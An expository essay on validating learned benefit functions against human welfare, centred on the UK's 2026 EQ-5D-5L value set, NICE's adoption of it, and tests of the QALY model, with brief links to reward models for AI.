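# Validating learned benefit functions against measures of human welfare

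## What it means to validate a measure of benefit

A benefit function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the people affected. Health services use one to compare treatments. They multiply years of life by a health value, where 1 is full health and 0 is dead, and add up the resulting quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Some governments compare policies by their effect on how people rate their own lives. Chatbot companies train reward models to score possible replies, then train the chatbot to give replies that score well. Validating a benefit function means finding out whether its numbers are good enough for how people use them.

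Welfare has no agreed standard of measurement, as length does. The British economist Francis Edgeworth, in *Mathematical psychics*, imagined a "hedonimeter", a machine that would record a person's pleasure from moment to moment. Colander (2007), in *Edgeworth's Hedonimeter and the Quest to Measure Utility*, recounts that Edgeworth thought utility was directly measurable and hoped the "physio-psychology" of his day would help measure it. Nobody has built the machine. Researchers can therefore check a benefit function only against other evidence of how people are doing: their choices, survey answers, reported feelings and later outcomes. This evidence is also imperfect, so when it disagrees with a benefit function, either may be at fault.

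### Three accounts of welfare

A working hedonimeter would not have settled what counts as a benefit, because philosophers disagree about whether pleasure is what makes a life go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes the three usual accounts of well-being.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham thought that the value of an experience depends on its intensity and duration. For a hedonist, the natural standard for validating a measure of benefit is what people report feeling, ideally at the time. The standard objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user any experiences she liked, such as writing a great novel, without her knowing that they weren't real. Many people think that this would be a bad life for her, even if it were pleasant.

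Desire theorists hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants. Their theory can explain what is wrong with life in the experience machine, since the user wanted to write a novel and has not written one. The theory owes its dominance to economics. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas anyone can observe a choice, so economists came to treat choices, and the sums that people will pay, as the evidence of welfare. But people want things that do them no good. Derek Parfit described a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong desire for itself every morning. If every satisfied desire counts, addiction to this drug improves a person's life. Desire theorists can reply that only informed desires count, meaning those a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. This makes the theory more plausible but welfare harder to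 measure, because nobody can observe the choices of a fully informed person.

The third account is a list of objective goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that benefit people for reasons other than the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. The evidence of benefit is whether people have these goods. *Measuring Subjective Wellbeing for Public Policy* (Dolan, Layard and Metcalfe, 2011) connects this account with policies on literacy, education and health care, and notes that nobody has settled what belongs on the list or how to weight the items. Critics also find it élitist to tell people that something is good for them when they neither want nor enjoy it.

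The choice between these accounts matters in practice. Dolan and colleagues cite work by Tessa Peasgood, who used a British household survey to compare objective welfare, preference satisfaction and reported well-being in the same individuals. The three diverged sharply for parents, for graduates, for people with long commutes, and between men and women. A benefit function tested on long-distance commuters could therefore pass or fail depending on which account the researcher had in mind. *Measuring well‐being for public policy* (Dolan and Peasgood, 2008) accordingly separates whether a measure captures the right concept from whether it captures that concept well.

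### One house move, four kinds of evidence

Suppose a woman moves from a small flat ten minutes from her office to a house with a garden an hour away, for the same rent. Her move is a revealed preference, because an observer can infer from her actual choice that she values the house enough to accept an extra hundred minutes of travel a day. A stated preference comes from a hypothetical choice. For example, an interviewer asks what she would pay to have the same house half an hour closer, and she says £150 a month, without having to pay it.

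Experienced utility is how good or bad a person's life feels while she lives it. A researcher could estimate it by messaging her phone at random moments to ask how she feels, then averaging her answers. Life satisfaction is her rating of her life as a whole. The Happier Lives Institute's *The measurement of wellbeing* recommends the question "How satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) reports that close to 90% of OECD member countries had collected data on life satisfaction in national household surveys by 2023.

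These four need not agree. When the woman chose the house, she was probably picturing the garden, not the road. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, call this the focusing illusion, in which people exaggerate the importance of whatever they are attending to. People also underestimate how much they will get used to a change. Both errors affect people's forecasts of how they will feel, so they can affect both real choices and survey answers.

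*Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) gives a starker case. A man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. His choices imply that the toasters are equally good, even though one of them hurts him. A similar gap appears in people without amnesia. The same paper describes a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, in which doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination for a random half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before. Those patients had more discomfort in total but remembered the procedure as less bad. In an earlier study, the correlation between how long a colonoscopy lasted and how patients rated it afterwards was only 0.03. People seem to remember roughly the worst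 moment and the last one. For a hedonist, this is a reason to distrust retrospective ratings and the choices people base on them.

Many psychologists treat life satisfaction as a broadly hedonist measure. *Life satisfaction theories*, a Happier Lives Institute working paper, argues instead that using it as the standard of welfare amounts to a kind of desire theory, one based on desires about one's life as a whole. The data give some support for distinguishing life satisfaction from feelings. According to Dolan and colleagues, unemployment is associated with much lower life satisfaction, but studies that ask people to reconstruct their feelings from the previous day generally find only a weak association between unemployment and those feelings.

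### Reliability and the kinds of validity

Most of the vocabulary of validation comes from psychology, where researchers needed it for measures of intelligence, attitudes and health. A measure is reliable if it gives nearly the same result when it is repeated on people who have not changed, or when a second interviewer uses it. It is valid if it measures what its users intend it to measure. A measure can be reliable without being valid, like bathroom scales that always read five kilos too heavy.

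With no gold standard to compare against, researchers assess validity indirectly. Content validity is how fully the questions cover what is being measured. Richardson (2010), in *Psychometric Validity and Multi Attribute Utility (MAU) Instruments*, uses the example of physical fitness, where measuring only the ability to run 100 metres leaves out dexterity, flexibility and endurance. Convergent validity means that the score correlates with another measure of the same thing, and known-group validity means that it separates groups that should differ, such as the sick and the healthy. Predictive validity means that the score forecasts the outcomes it should. For instance, the OECD cites studies that link people's life satisfaction and related feelings to their later health, employment and voting. Construct validity is the broader term for whether a score behaves as theory predicts for the thing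 being measured, and convergent and known-group results are the usual evidence for it.

Ngwira, Maheswaran and colleagues (2023), in *Psychometric performance of the Chichewa versions...*, ran such tests on two versions of a five-question health questionnaire, one with three answer options per question and one with five. They gave both versions to 289 children and adolescents in Malawi. For convergent validity, they required a correlation of at least 0.4 with a 23-item questionnaire, and both versions met this overall, though not on every dimension. Both versions also separated sick from healthy children. As the researchers had predicted, scores did not differ by age or gender. Scores did differ by school grade, which they had not predicted.

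These results are respectable, but they don't establish that the health values reflect how much each problem matters to the children. No suitable weights existed for these children, so the team converted their answers into health values using weights from surveys of adults in the United States. A questionnaire can distinguish sick children from healthy ones very well even if the weights are wrong.

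For similar reasons, Richardson objects to the phrase "has been validated", which suggests permanent approval. He prefers to speak of degrees of confidence in a measure in a particular context. For example, a hearing test may capture the ability to communicate in the general population but fail completely among deaf people who sign. He adds that confidence should depend on how difficult a test the measure has passed. Two general questionnaires about quality of life will nearly always correlate, so a correlation between them is weak evidence. It would be strong evidence if health values predicted people's real treatment choices better than anything else did.

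### Why a measure of preference needs its own tests

Brazier and Deverill (1999), in *A checklist for judging preference‐based measures of health related quality of life*, argue that psychologists and economists are trying to measure different things. A psychological health scale describes how much a patient's health has changed, while an economist comparing treatments needs to know how much the change is worth. *A review of the use of health status measures in economic evaluation* (Brazier, Deverill and colleagues, 1999), a study for Britain's National Health Service, gives the full argument. In its example, regaining the ability to climb stairs is a large improvement in health but is worth little to someone who lives in a bungalow. A small reduction in pain may be worth a great deal.

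If this is right, several of the usual tests can mislead. Older people have worse health on average, but they do not necessarily place a lower value on their own state, so a preference measure that fails to separate old from young may be working correctly. Tests of responsiveness can mislead too. Psychologists often express responsiveness as an effect size, the average change in a score divided by its standard deviation. A change can have a large effect size, and so be easy to detect against the noise, even if nobody cares about it.

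Brazier and colleagues keep the psychological tests. Their checklist includes practicality and reliability, and divides validity into three parts. The first is description, which covers whether the questions address the right aspects of health and whether the raw answers, before weighting, pick up known differences. Content and construct validity belong here. The second is valuation, which covers whose values went into the weights, what the model assumes about preferences, whether respondents had to give something up when choosing, and how good the survey was. The third, which they call the acid test, is whether the values agree with people's preferences in practice. They rank the evidence for this in three tiers.

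Revealed preferences come first, but in health care they are hard to obtain, because patients often do not know what a treatment will do and doctors make many of the decisions for them. The paper still considers the attempt worthwhile, and gives the example of treatments that people buy for themselves, such as in vitro fertilisation.

A measure can also be tested against stated preferences. Patients can rank the states they were in before and after surgery, or researchers can compare a questionnaire's values with those that patients give directly in a time trade-off, an interview task in which people say how many years of life they would give up to avoid a health state. Erik Nord proposed also asking people whether they accept what the values imply. If full health has the value 1, state A has 0.4 and state B has 0.7, then curing a patient in A gains 0.6 and curing one in B gains 0.3, so curing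 one patient in A should be as good as curing two in B for the same length of time. Some people who reject this conclusion may be objecting on grounds of fairness rather than disagreeing with the values.

The last type of evidence is hypothesised preferences, where the researcher assumes that patients would prefer, say, a milder condition to a more severe one and checks whether the scores reflect this. This is close to known-group validity, and the same cautions apply, but in practice it may be the only test available. Ngwira and colleagues had no data on revealed or stated preferences, so they tested whether the health values reflected differences in self-rated health. They expected the version with five answer options to do better, but it was 31–91% less efficient than the version with three.

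Some health economists doubted that the exercise was sensible. Alan Williams compared the search for validity in this field to chasing a will-o'-the-wisp. Amiram Gafni and Stephen Birch held that an economic measure gets its validity from the theory behind it, so researchers should test the theory rather than the instrument. Their position is reasonable but incomplete, because a sound theory does not guarantee that respondents understood the interview or that the questions covered what matters to them. The more serious limit of the acid test is that it uses preference as the standard of welfare. The man with the two toasters would pass it because his choices fully agree with his stated values, even though he gets a shock on many mornings.

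### The general form of a learned benefit function

The questionnaires that Brazier and colleagues reviewed describe far more health states than anyone could value in interviews. One version of the EQ-5D, which has five questions with three possible answers each, describes 243 states, and the third version of the Health Utilities Index describes 972,000. Researchers therefore ask people to value a sample of the states and use a model to estimate the values of the rest. The result is a learned benefit function, meaning one whose weights are fitted to human data by regression or machine learning.

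A learned benefit function is fitted to cases that people have judged. Each case *i* has a description *x*ᵢ, such as questionnaire answers or the text of a chatbot's reply, and a human judgement *y*ᵢ. The researcher picks a type of model *f*(*x*; *w*) with adjustable weights *w*. In the simplest type, the score is a weighted sum, *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and so on. A fitting procedure then finds the weights *ŵ* that minimise some measure of error between the model's scores and the human judgements. A case that nobody has judged gets the score *f*(*x*; *ŵ*). A reward model has the same structure with many more weights, and its *y* is usually a record of which of two replies a person preferred.

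A learned benefit function depends on what *y* is. Suppose a researcher has data on a thousand people like the woman with the garden, and *x* includes the length of the commute and the size of the home. The researcher could fit the weights to the homes they chose, the rents they said they would pay, their feelings during the day or their life satisfaction. The four resulting benefit functions may each give a different weight to an hour in traffic. The usual test in machine learning is whether the model predicts *y* for people it was not fitted to. This shows how well the model has learned the judgements, but predictive accuracy alone cannot show whether those judgements track welfare.

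### Validity as a measure and validity as a target

All the tests so far concern whether the score tracks welfare in ordinary data, across people and situations as they happen to be. Once an organisation adopts the score as an optimisation target, which it builds or trains a system to raise, it also needs to know whether raising the score raises welfare.

A score can correlate well with welfare, but raising the score can still lower welfare. Richardson shows how this can happen even with a questionnaire. Suppose that true welfare depends equally on the home and on free time, and that a score counts only the home. In ordinary data, richer people may have more of both, so the score correlates well with welfare and passes a test of convergent validity. A planner then tries to raise the score by moving everyone to larger houses far from work. Each household gains two points for the home and loses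 four for free time, so the score rises by two and welfare falls by two.

Scales with too few answers cause a related problem. If the only options are "no pain", "mild pain" and "extreme pain", a treatment can bring real relief without changing anyone's answer, while a smaller improvement that crosses the boundary between two answers registers as a large gain. An agency that funds treatments by their effect on the score will then choose the one that helps less.

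Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, adapts the second question to AI systems that learn their goals from people. People can value things by choosing them, wanting them, judging them good or taking pleasure in them, and a system could learn from any of these. He proposes that a life that scores highly on the resulting metric should be good for the person living it. He uses the philosophers' accounts to check this, asking which objective goods a high-scoring life might lack, and he is wary of any metric that would give a high score to a life of simulated experience or direct brain stimulation. Ordinary validation would not reveal this fault, because such lives are absent from the data that a function learns from.

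Answering the second question requires evidence from cases where somebody has raised the score. The cleanest design is a randomised trial in which one group gets the system or policy that raises the score, another does not, and researchers compare the groups using evidence of welfare that is independent of the score. If they compare the groups on the score itself, they learn only that the system or policy can raise it.

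## The UK's EQ-5D-5L value set, a benefit function fitted to interviews

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments to pay for. In August 2026 it adopted a new benefit function for this purpose, which researchers had fitted to interviews with 1,200 members of the UK public. The fitting and checking are unusually well documented, partly because NICE had rejected an earlier version after reviewers found fault with it.

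The function scores answers to the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire that the EuroQol Research Foundation develops and licenses. Patients rate themselves on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each dimension has five levels: no problems, slight problems, moderate problems, severe problems, and extreme problems or being unable to do the activity. The answers form a five-digit code, with 11111 for full health and 55555 for the worst state (*How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?*, a 2026 release from ISPOR, a professional society of health economists). The value set is the fitted model that turns each of the 3,125 possible codes into a health value.

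The older three-level version, the EQ-5D-3L, has only 243 states, and its UK values come from interviews in 1993. EuroQol introduced the five-level version in 2009 to pick up smaller differences in health. Hospitals and drug companies have used it widely since, but NICE did not accept a value set for it until 2026.

### Trading years of life for health

The values come from a time trade-off. An interviewer describes a health state, say 21232, and asks the participant to compare living in it for ten years and then dying with living a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the healthy life until the participant finds the two equally good. If that happens at seven years, the state gets the value 7/10 = 0.7. If the participant would give up no time to avoid the state, its value is 1. This calculation assumes that ten years in a state are worth ten times as much as one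 year, which researchers have tested separately against people's choices.

The procedure does not work for a state that a participant considers worse than being dead. She would rather die now than live in it for ten years, and the interviewer cannot offer her fewer than zero healthy years. For these states, the interviewer adds ten years of full health, the "lead time", before the ten years in the state. The participant compares this twenty-year life with a shorter life in full health. Suppose she finds them equally good when the shorter life lasts six years, which means she would give up four healthy years to avoid ten years in the state. If *v* is the value of the state, then 10 + 10*v* = 6, so *v* = −0.4.

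Economists call the combination of the two procedures the composite time trade-off. Its lowest possible value is −1, which a state receives when the participant would give up the whole lead time. This floor depends on the length of the lead time chosen for the task, and a lead time of twenty years would allow values down to −2. A participant who thinks a state is worse than −1 cannot say so.

The task is strange, and most people need practice. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* describes an early test in Rotterdam, where interviewers began with the example of living in a wheelchair. They interviewed people face to face because earlier studies had found that the task did not work in groups or online. The UK interviewers used the same example, then three practice states, before asking for the ten valuations that counted.

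### Values for states that nobody judged

The UK study asked participants about 102 of the 3,125 states, and a regression model estimates the values of the others. The model starts from 1 and subtracts a decrement for each problem. Each of the five dimensions has four levels below "no problems", and each of these levels has its own decrement, so the model has 20 weights.

State 21232 can again serve as an example, this time with invented decrements. Slight problems with mobility and with usual activities each subtract 0.05 from 1, moderate pain subtracts 0.10 and slight anxiety subtracts 0.08. Self-care is fine, so it subtracts nothing. The value is 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.72, even if no participant considered this combination.

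The extrapolation assumes that problems add up, so severe pain lowers the value by the same amount whether or not the person is also severely depressed. This may be wrong in either direction, since depression might make pain harder to bear, or a person whose life is already very bad might lose less from one more problem. The old three-level values included one departure from simple addition, an extra deduction of 0.269 for any state with an extreme problem on at least one dimension.

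Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023) defend the simpler model in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life*, the protocol for the new study. They know of no evidence in existing data that specific pairs of problems interact, and estimating every interaction would require an unmanageable number of health states. They still planned to test a general adjustment for people with severe problems on more than one dimension, and to keep it only if it was statistically significant, stable and sensible.

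### The value set that failed its checks

In *Valuing health-related quality of life*, Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018) made the first attempt to value the five-level questionnaire for England. Their 996 participants each completed ten time trade-offs and seven discrete choice tasks, in which they chose the better of two health states. A hybrid model combined the two kinds of answer. The worst state received −0.285, and only 5.1% of states had values below zero, compared with more than a third in the old three-level set.

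Mónica Hernández Alava, Stephen Pudney and Allan Wailoo, of a publicly funded research unit, then carried out an independent quality assurance, and NICE sought further expert advice. The 2023 protocol lists the resulting criticisms but does not assess them. Many participants appeared not to have understood the task or not to have engaged with it. A large share of their answers were exactly 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1, which people who want to finish quickly will tend to choose because these values take the fewest moves to reach. Some people valued a worse state more highly than a better one. Answers also depended on who conducted the interview, and the 48 interviewers often failed to follow the instructions. Participants made little use of the task for states worse than dead, which could have made the worst states look better than people thought they were.

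The reviewers also objected to the sample and the model. Only 47.7% of the 2,220 sampled addresses yielded a response, and the participants did not appear representative in age, sex, ethnicity or education. The model treated an answer of 1 as if the participant might have wanted to give a higher value, although 1 means full health and nothing on this scale is better than that. The reviewers also found the combination of two kinds of data hard to interpret. Nobody independent had checked the data while the interviews were going on.

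Devlin and colleagues disputed some of the criticisms outright in replies published in 2018 and 2020. Their original paper had also offered some evidence for the value set, since more severe states generally received lower values. This is a weak test, because even a careless participant will usually notice that extreme pain is worse than slight pain.

According to the protocol, researchers have no agreed standard for when one person's answers are too poor to use. The share of "problematic" answers in the 2018 data varied widely with the definition. Someone may honestly value a state at 0.5, and even conscientious people give some inconsistent answers, because they see the states in random order, learn during the first few tasks and tire during the last. These difficulties do not excuse interviewers who ignored their instructions, and NICE could not have used them to work out how far the faults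 had distorted the weights.

NICE's *Expert advice on EQ-5D-5L* says that values that misrepresented the public's preferences could lead to bad decisions about public money, but that a new study would be slow and expensive. NICE chose the new study, and in the meantime its *Position statement* told companies to convert five-level answers into the old three-level values using a statistical mapping.

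This fallback was also flawed, because it sometimes gave worse health a higher value. *Transition-Level Utility Implications of the 2026 UK EQ-5D-5L Value Set*, by Mumford, Candlish and colleagues, examines all 12,500 ways in which one dimension can get worse by one level. Under a version of the mapping that NICE later recommended, the health value rose in 1,425 of them (11.4%), so a treatment that made a patient slightly worse could have counted as beneficial.

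### The second attempt

Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) completed the replacement in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*. Between January and September 2023, they interviewed 1,200 adults from all four UK nations, each of whom valued ten health states. Of the 102 states in the study, 86 came from EuroQol's international protocol and 16 from a study in India. The team chose those 16 because they most improved the model's predictions when added to the standard set.

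The team dropped the discrete choice tasks and used only time trade-offs, which made the model easier to follow. The team planned for about 13 interviewers to conduct around 100 interviews each. Newer interview software checked their work every week and flagged an interview if the interviewer had not explained the task for states worse than dead, had spent under three minutes on the first practice question, or had completed the ten valuations in under five minutes. It also flagged interviews in which the participant valued the worst state at least 0.5 above their lowest value. If 40% of an interviewer's interviews were flagged, the team discarded that person's data and retrained them, then removed them from the study if they failed again.

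At the end, participants saw the ranking that their ten answers implied and could mark any state they would now reconsider. The team left the marked answers out of the model but did not exclude answers just for being inconsistent. That seems right, because excluding them would have made the data look more orderly than people's preferences are.

A separate quality control team reviewed the data after the pilot, at roughly 20%, 40% and 60% of the interviews, and at the end. The steering group had to approve each continuation. One member was the economist Charles Manski, who had advised NICE on the 2018 set and whose report is among the critiques that the protocol addresses. Other members represented NICE, the health service, the government and EuroQol, the foundation that owns the questionnaire and paid for the study. Involving EuroQol and the people who would use the values probably helped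 get the result accepted, but it makes the checks less independent than a review by outsiders afterwards.

The team fixed the rules for choosing a model before the interviews began, which prevents researchers from trying many models and picking one whose values they like. The protocol lists four candidate regressions and four criteria in order of priority. The first criterion is logical consistency, meaning that the value must never rise when health gets worse. The others are the number of statistically significant weights, the balance of fit against complexity on two standard measures, and the average size of the error.

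The selected model was a random effects Tobit model. The Tobit part treats an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower", because the task cannot record lower values. The random effects account for some people giving higher values than others across all ten states they valued. According to a summary of the paper, the model cannot handle every feature of the data at once.

The resulting values run from 1 down to −0.567 for state 55555. The lowest value in the old three-level set is similar, at −0.594, but most other states now have higher values. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) gives the average across all possible states as 0.322 in the new set and 0.137 in the old. According to the Office of Health Economics' *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, anxiety or depression and usual activities now count for relatively more, mobility and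 self-care count for less, and pain still counts for most. People may care more about mental health than they did in the 1990s, but the questionnaire and the interview also changed, and the published comparison cannot show how much each of these contributed.

### How much the checks can show

The checks on the new value set are good evidence that the interviews were conducted competently, and they support the claim that the model summarises the answers fairly. They provide much less evidence about whether the answers reflect what health is worth to people.

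Mumford and colleagues found that, under the new value set, none of the 12,500 worsening steps raises the value. This improves on the mapping, but it does not independently confirm the weights, because the protocol required the team to merge any two adjacent levels that came out in the wrong order. Any weights that met this requirement, even badly wrong ones, would have produced the same result.

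The gap between the two five-level studies is more worrying. They used the same questionnaire, the same basic trade-off and 86 of the same states, with samples drawn mainly or wholly from England, yet the worst state scored −0.285 in one and −0.567 in the other. A change in public opinion between the studies seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. Better explanations of the task for states worse than dead, and a different model, are more plausible causes. If so, the bottom of the scale depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. The newer figure deserves more trust because the interviews were better, but neither study had an outside standard to check its figure against.

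The new study also left some weaknesses unfixed. The team recruited volunteers through mailshots, social media and word of mouth, so it could not calculate a response rate. Quotas made the sample match the population on age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation, but they cannot ensure a match on attitudes to illness and death. About 92% of the interviews took place over Zoom. The team's pilot had found that video did not change the values themselves, although the data were worse in some respects. The value set also gives one number per health state, so it averages over people who would give up half their remaining life to escape severe pain and people who would give up almost none.

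Nearly all of this work falls under valuation in Brazier and Deverill's checklist. It did not include the decisive test, which is whether the values agree with the preferences people show in practice.

### What depends on the weights

NICE calculates a treatment's cost per QALY by dividing its extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings. A lower figure means better value. NICE's committees now judge medicines against a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, under a change announced in the spring (NICE, 2026). A new value set alters the number of QALYs, so it can move a drug across the threshold even if its price and effects on patients stay the same.

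Biz and colleagues estimated how much this would matter. NICE gave them the economic models behind 39 decisions from 37 appraisals, a sample they had chosen to include enough drugs that extend life and enough that only improve it. They converted the health values in each model from the old set to the new one and changed nothing else. To do this, they used a survey in which about 50,000 people had filled in both questionnaires. The table gives the median changes NICE later reported.

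| Type of medicine | Decisions | Change in QALYs gained | Change in cost per QALY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Non-cancer, extends life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Non-cancer, does not extend life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

All 17 cancer drugs gained QALYs, and all 11 decisions in the bottom row lost them. The two percentages in each row differ because the cost per QALY is roughly inversely proportional to the number of QALYs. If a drug provides 37% fewer QALYs for the same money, each QALY costs 1/0.63 times as much, an increase of about 59%.

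An example with invented numbers shows why the groups move in opposite directions. Suppose a skin disease has the value 0.5 without treatment and 0.8 with it, so a year of treatment gains 0.3 QALYs. The new value set raises both values, to 0.7 and 0.9, but it raises the lower one more, so the gain falls to 0.2 QALYs. If the drug costs an extra £6,000 a year, its cost per QALY rises from £20,000 to £30,000.

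Now suppose a cancer drug gives patients one more year of life in a health state whose value has also risen from 0.5 to 0.7. Without the drug they would be dead for that year, and death is still valued at 0, so the gain rises from 0.5 to 0.7 QALYs, or by 40%. If the drug costs an extra £15,000, the cost per QALY falls from £30,000 to about £21,400. For drugs that both improve and extend life, the cost per QALY can rise or fall, and it fell in 7 of the 11 non-cancer decisions of this kind.

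The old deduction of 0.269 for any extreme problem probably contributed to the gap. It applied to 211 of the 243 three-level states, and a treatment that relieved a patient's only extreme problem recovered the whole amount. It is hard to say whether the deduction accurately reflected how people feel about extreme problems or was an artefact of the 1993 survey. The answer determines whether treatments for chronic conditions used to get too much credit or now get too little.

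The size of the effect is uncertain because the sample was purposive and Biz and colleagues had to predict what patients would have answered on the longer questionnaire. NICE's consultation document, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), also notes that most of the drugs that do not extend life already had very small QALY gains. A modest price cut could therefore bring their cost per QALY back down. The direction of the effect is more certain, because it follows from the narrower spread of the new values.

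The treatments that lose include those for migraine, ulcerative colitis, severe eczema and psoriasis. In its equality assessment, NICE says that people with multiple sclerosis and Duchenne muscular dystrophy may also be worse off, and that people with cancer are likely to benefit.

Erik Nord proposed asking people whether they accept what a set of values implies, and the same could be done with the new value set. OHE reports that when researchers ask how the health service should treat people near the end of life, many say it should put better quality of life ahead of longer survival. The new weights shift priority towards longer survival. This conflict doesn't show that the weights are wrong, since the interviews asked people about their own health and the other studies asked about priorities for everyone. But NICE uses the answers about personal health to make decisions for everyone, so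 it needs a reason to think they are suited to that purpose.

### NICE's decision

NICE decided early on that the impact study would not influence whether it adopted the values, and its scope for the update describes the study as an "educational exercise". This rule is sensible because an agency that accepted or rejected weights according to which drugs they favoured would no longer be measuring anything. But it also means that surprising consequences could not count as evidence against the weights, and the field has few other ways to detect a mistake.

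The consultation ran from 15 April to 13 May 2026. Lamb (2026) reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, written for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, that NICE confirmed on 27 August in an interim methods statement that it would adopt the new value set for medicine appraisals and guidelines. The association had done its own review of 71 appraisals and found the same pattern. It warned that patients could lose access to some medicines or face restrictions on them, though the industry has an obvious interest in the matter. NICE expects no significant harm to access, but it bases this on confidential price data that outsiders cannot check.

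In the consultation, NICE proposed to apply the new values only to evaluations that start after the change, and not to reopen old recommendations solely because the values had changed. It also promised to train its committees on which patients might lose out, and to remind them that they can accept other evidence where the EQ-5D is unsuitable. Companies with data from the three-level questionnaire would have to convert them to the new values, so the mapping would still be used, but in the opposite direction. Biz and colleagues expect drug companies to take notice too, since they can see from the weights which kinds of health gain NICE will pay more for.

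## QALYs tested against choices and patients' experience

Even if the interviews behind the health values were perfect, multiplying the values by years of life would match people's preferences only if those preferences had a certain structure. Researchers have tested for this structure in experiments and compared health values with other questionnaires, real decisions and patients' reports.

### When health and years can be multiplied

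Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein (1980), in *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status*, worked out when QALYs can represent a person's preferences. They had in mind patients with heart or kidney disease, whose best treatment may depend on how they weigh a longer life against a healthier one. The theory assumes expected utility: a person gives each possible outcome a number, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. QALYs can serve as these numbers if the person's preferences meet three further conditions.

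One condition for QALYs to represent a person's preferences is that length and quality of life are independent. Her ranking of health states, and of gambles between them, must not depend on how long she will live, and her ranking of gambles over length of life must not depend on her health. Her preferences would break this condition if she would choose moderate pain over using a wheelchair for one year, because a year is too short to get used to the wheelchair, but would choose the wheelchair for thirty years.

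Another condition is constant proportional trade-off. If someone would give up two years out of ten to be rid of back pain, they must also be willing to give up four years out of twenty, or about ten weeks out of one year. Without this condition, a value from an interview about ten years of illness might not apply to an illness that lasts a few months.

She must also be risk neutral over healthy years, so that only the average number of years matters to her. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of being indifferent between gaining one year for certain and having an even chance of gaining two years or none.

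If all this holds, the utility of living *T* years in health state *Q* is

*U*(*Q*, *T*) = *H*(*Q*) × *T*,

where *H*(*Q*) is the health value.

Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, derived the same formula more simply. If a person is risk neutral in every health state, her utility in each state rises linearly with the number of years, so *U*(*Q*, *T*) = *C*(*Q*) + *V*(*Q*) × *T*. *C*(*Q*) must be the same for all states because nobody cares which health state she spends zero years in. Subtracting this constant leaves the QALY formula. Risk neutrality in every health state therefore implies the other two conditions, so a critic who accepts it cannot consistently reject constant proportional trade-off.

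Risk neutrality is also the condition that people most obviously violate. Suppose an operation offers an even chance of twenty healthy years or death during surgery, while a drug offers eight healthy years for certain. The operation is worth 10 QALYs on average and the drug is worth 8, so the formula favours the operation. But suppose a patient values each extra year less than the one before, and her utility is the square root of the number of years. The operation gives her an expected utility of 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.24 and the drug gives her √8 ≈ 2.83, so she rationally prefers the drug.

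Bleichrodt and colleagues concluded from the studies available in 1997 that risk neutrality generally does not hold, and that QALYs are at best an approximation. Discounting future years improves the approximation, because it also makes later years add less. Turner and colleagues describe GRACE, a newer framework in which the value of a health gain can depend on people's attitudes to risk and on how ill they were to begin with. The ordinary QALY is a special case of GRACE.

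Defenders of QALYs can reply that a health service aims to produce health, not to satisfy preferences. Turner and colleagues say that economic evaluations usually take this view. An agency may then count every healthy year equally even though patients do not. The reply is fair, but it weakens the link between QALYs and what people want. The weights for health states come from people's preferences between lives of different lengths, so an agency that uses those weights needs some reason to ignore the same preferences when it adds up the years.

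### Whether equal gains are equally good

Tests of other parts of the QALY model have had mixed results. *A QALY loss is a QALY loss is a QALY loss* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2018) tested whether people's reluctance to lose years of life depends on how healthy they would be in those years. It found no systematic dependence, as one would expect if people value length and quality of life independently.

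The formula also implies that equal gains are equally good for a person wherever she starts, so an improvement from 0.2 to 0.4 should be worth as much to her as one from 0.6 to 0.8. *Comparing increments in utility of health. An individual-based approach* describes a test of this with 170 people in the UK. Each participant saw two gains of equal size from different starting points and said which would be better for her personally. So few were indifferent that the researchers could reject the hypothesis that people value the two gains equally in every version of the experiment.

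People preferred different gains in different versions. Students mostly chose the gain from the worse starting point. Those who placed health states on a visual scale from 0 to 1 thought a gain from 0.75 to 1 was about as good as a gain from 0.5 to 0.66. Members of the public who read EQ-5D descriptions tended to choose the gain from the better starting point.

The version with EQ-5D descriptions is also a weak test, because the researchers assumed that each participant shared the population's average values. A participant might have preferred one gain simply because she considered it larger. The visual scale avoids this problem, but participants don't have to give anything up when they use it. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that subtracting one health value from another measures the benefit of a treatment, but little guidance on how to adjust the result.

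### Two interviews that should agree

The standard gamble is another way to obtain health values, besides time trade-off. The interviewer offers a choice between living in a health state for certain and a gamble that leads to either perfect health or death. The interviewer varies the chance of perfect health until the participant finds the two options equally good. If this happens at 80%, the state gets the value 0.8, because perfect health is valued at 1 and death at 0, so the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

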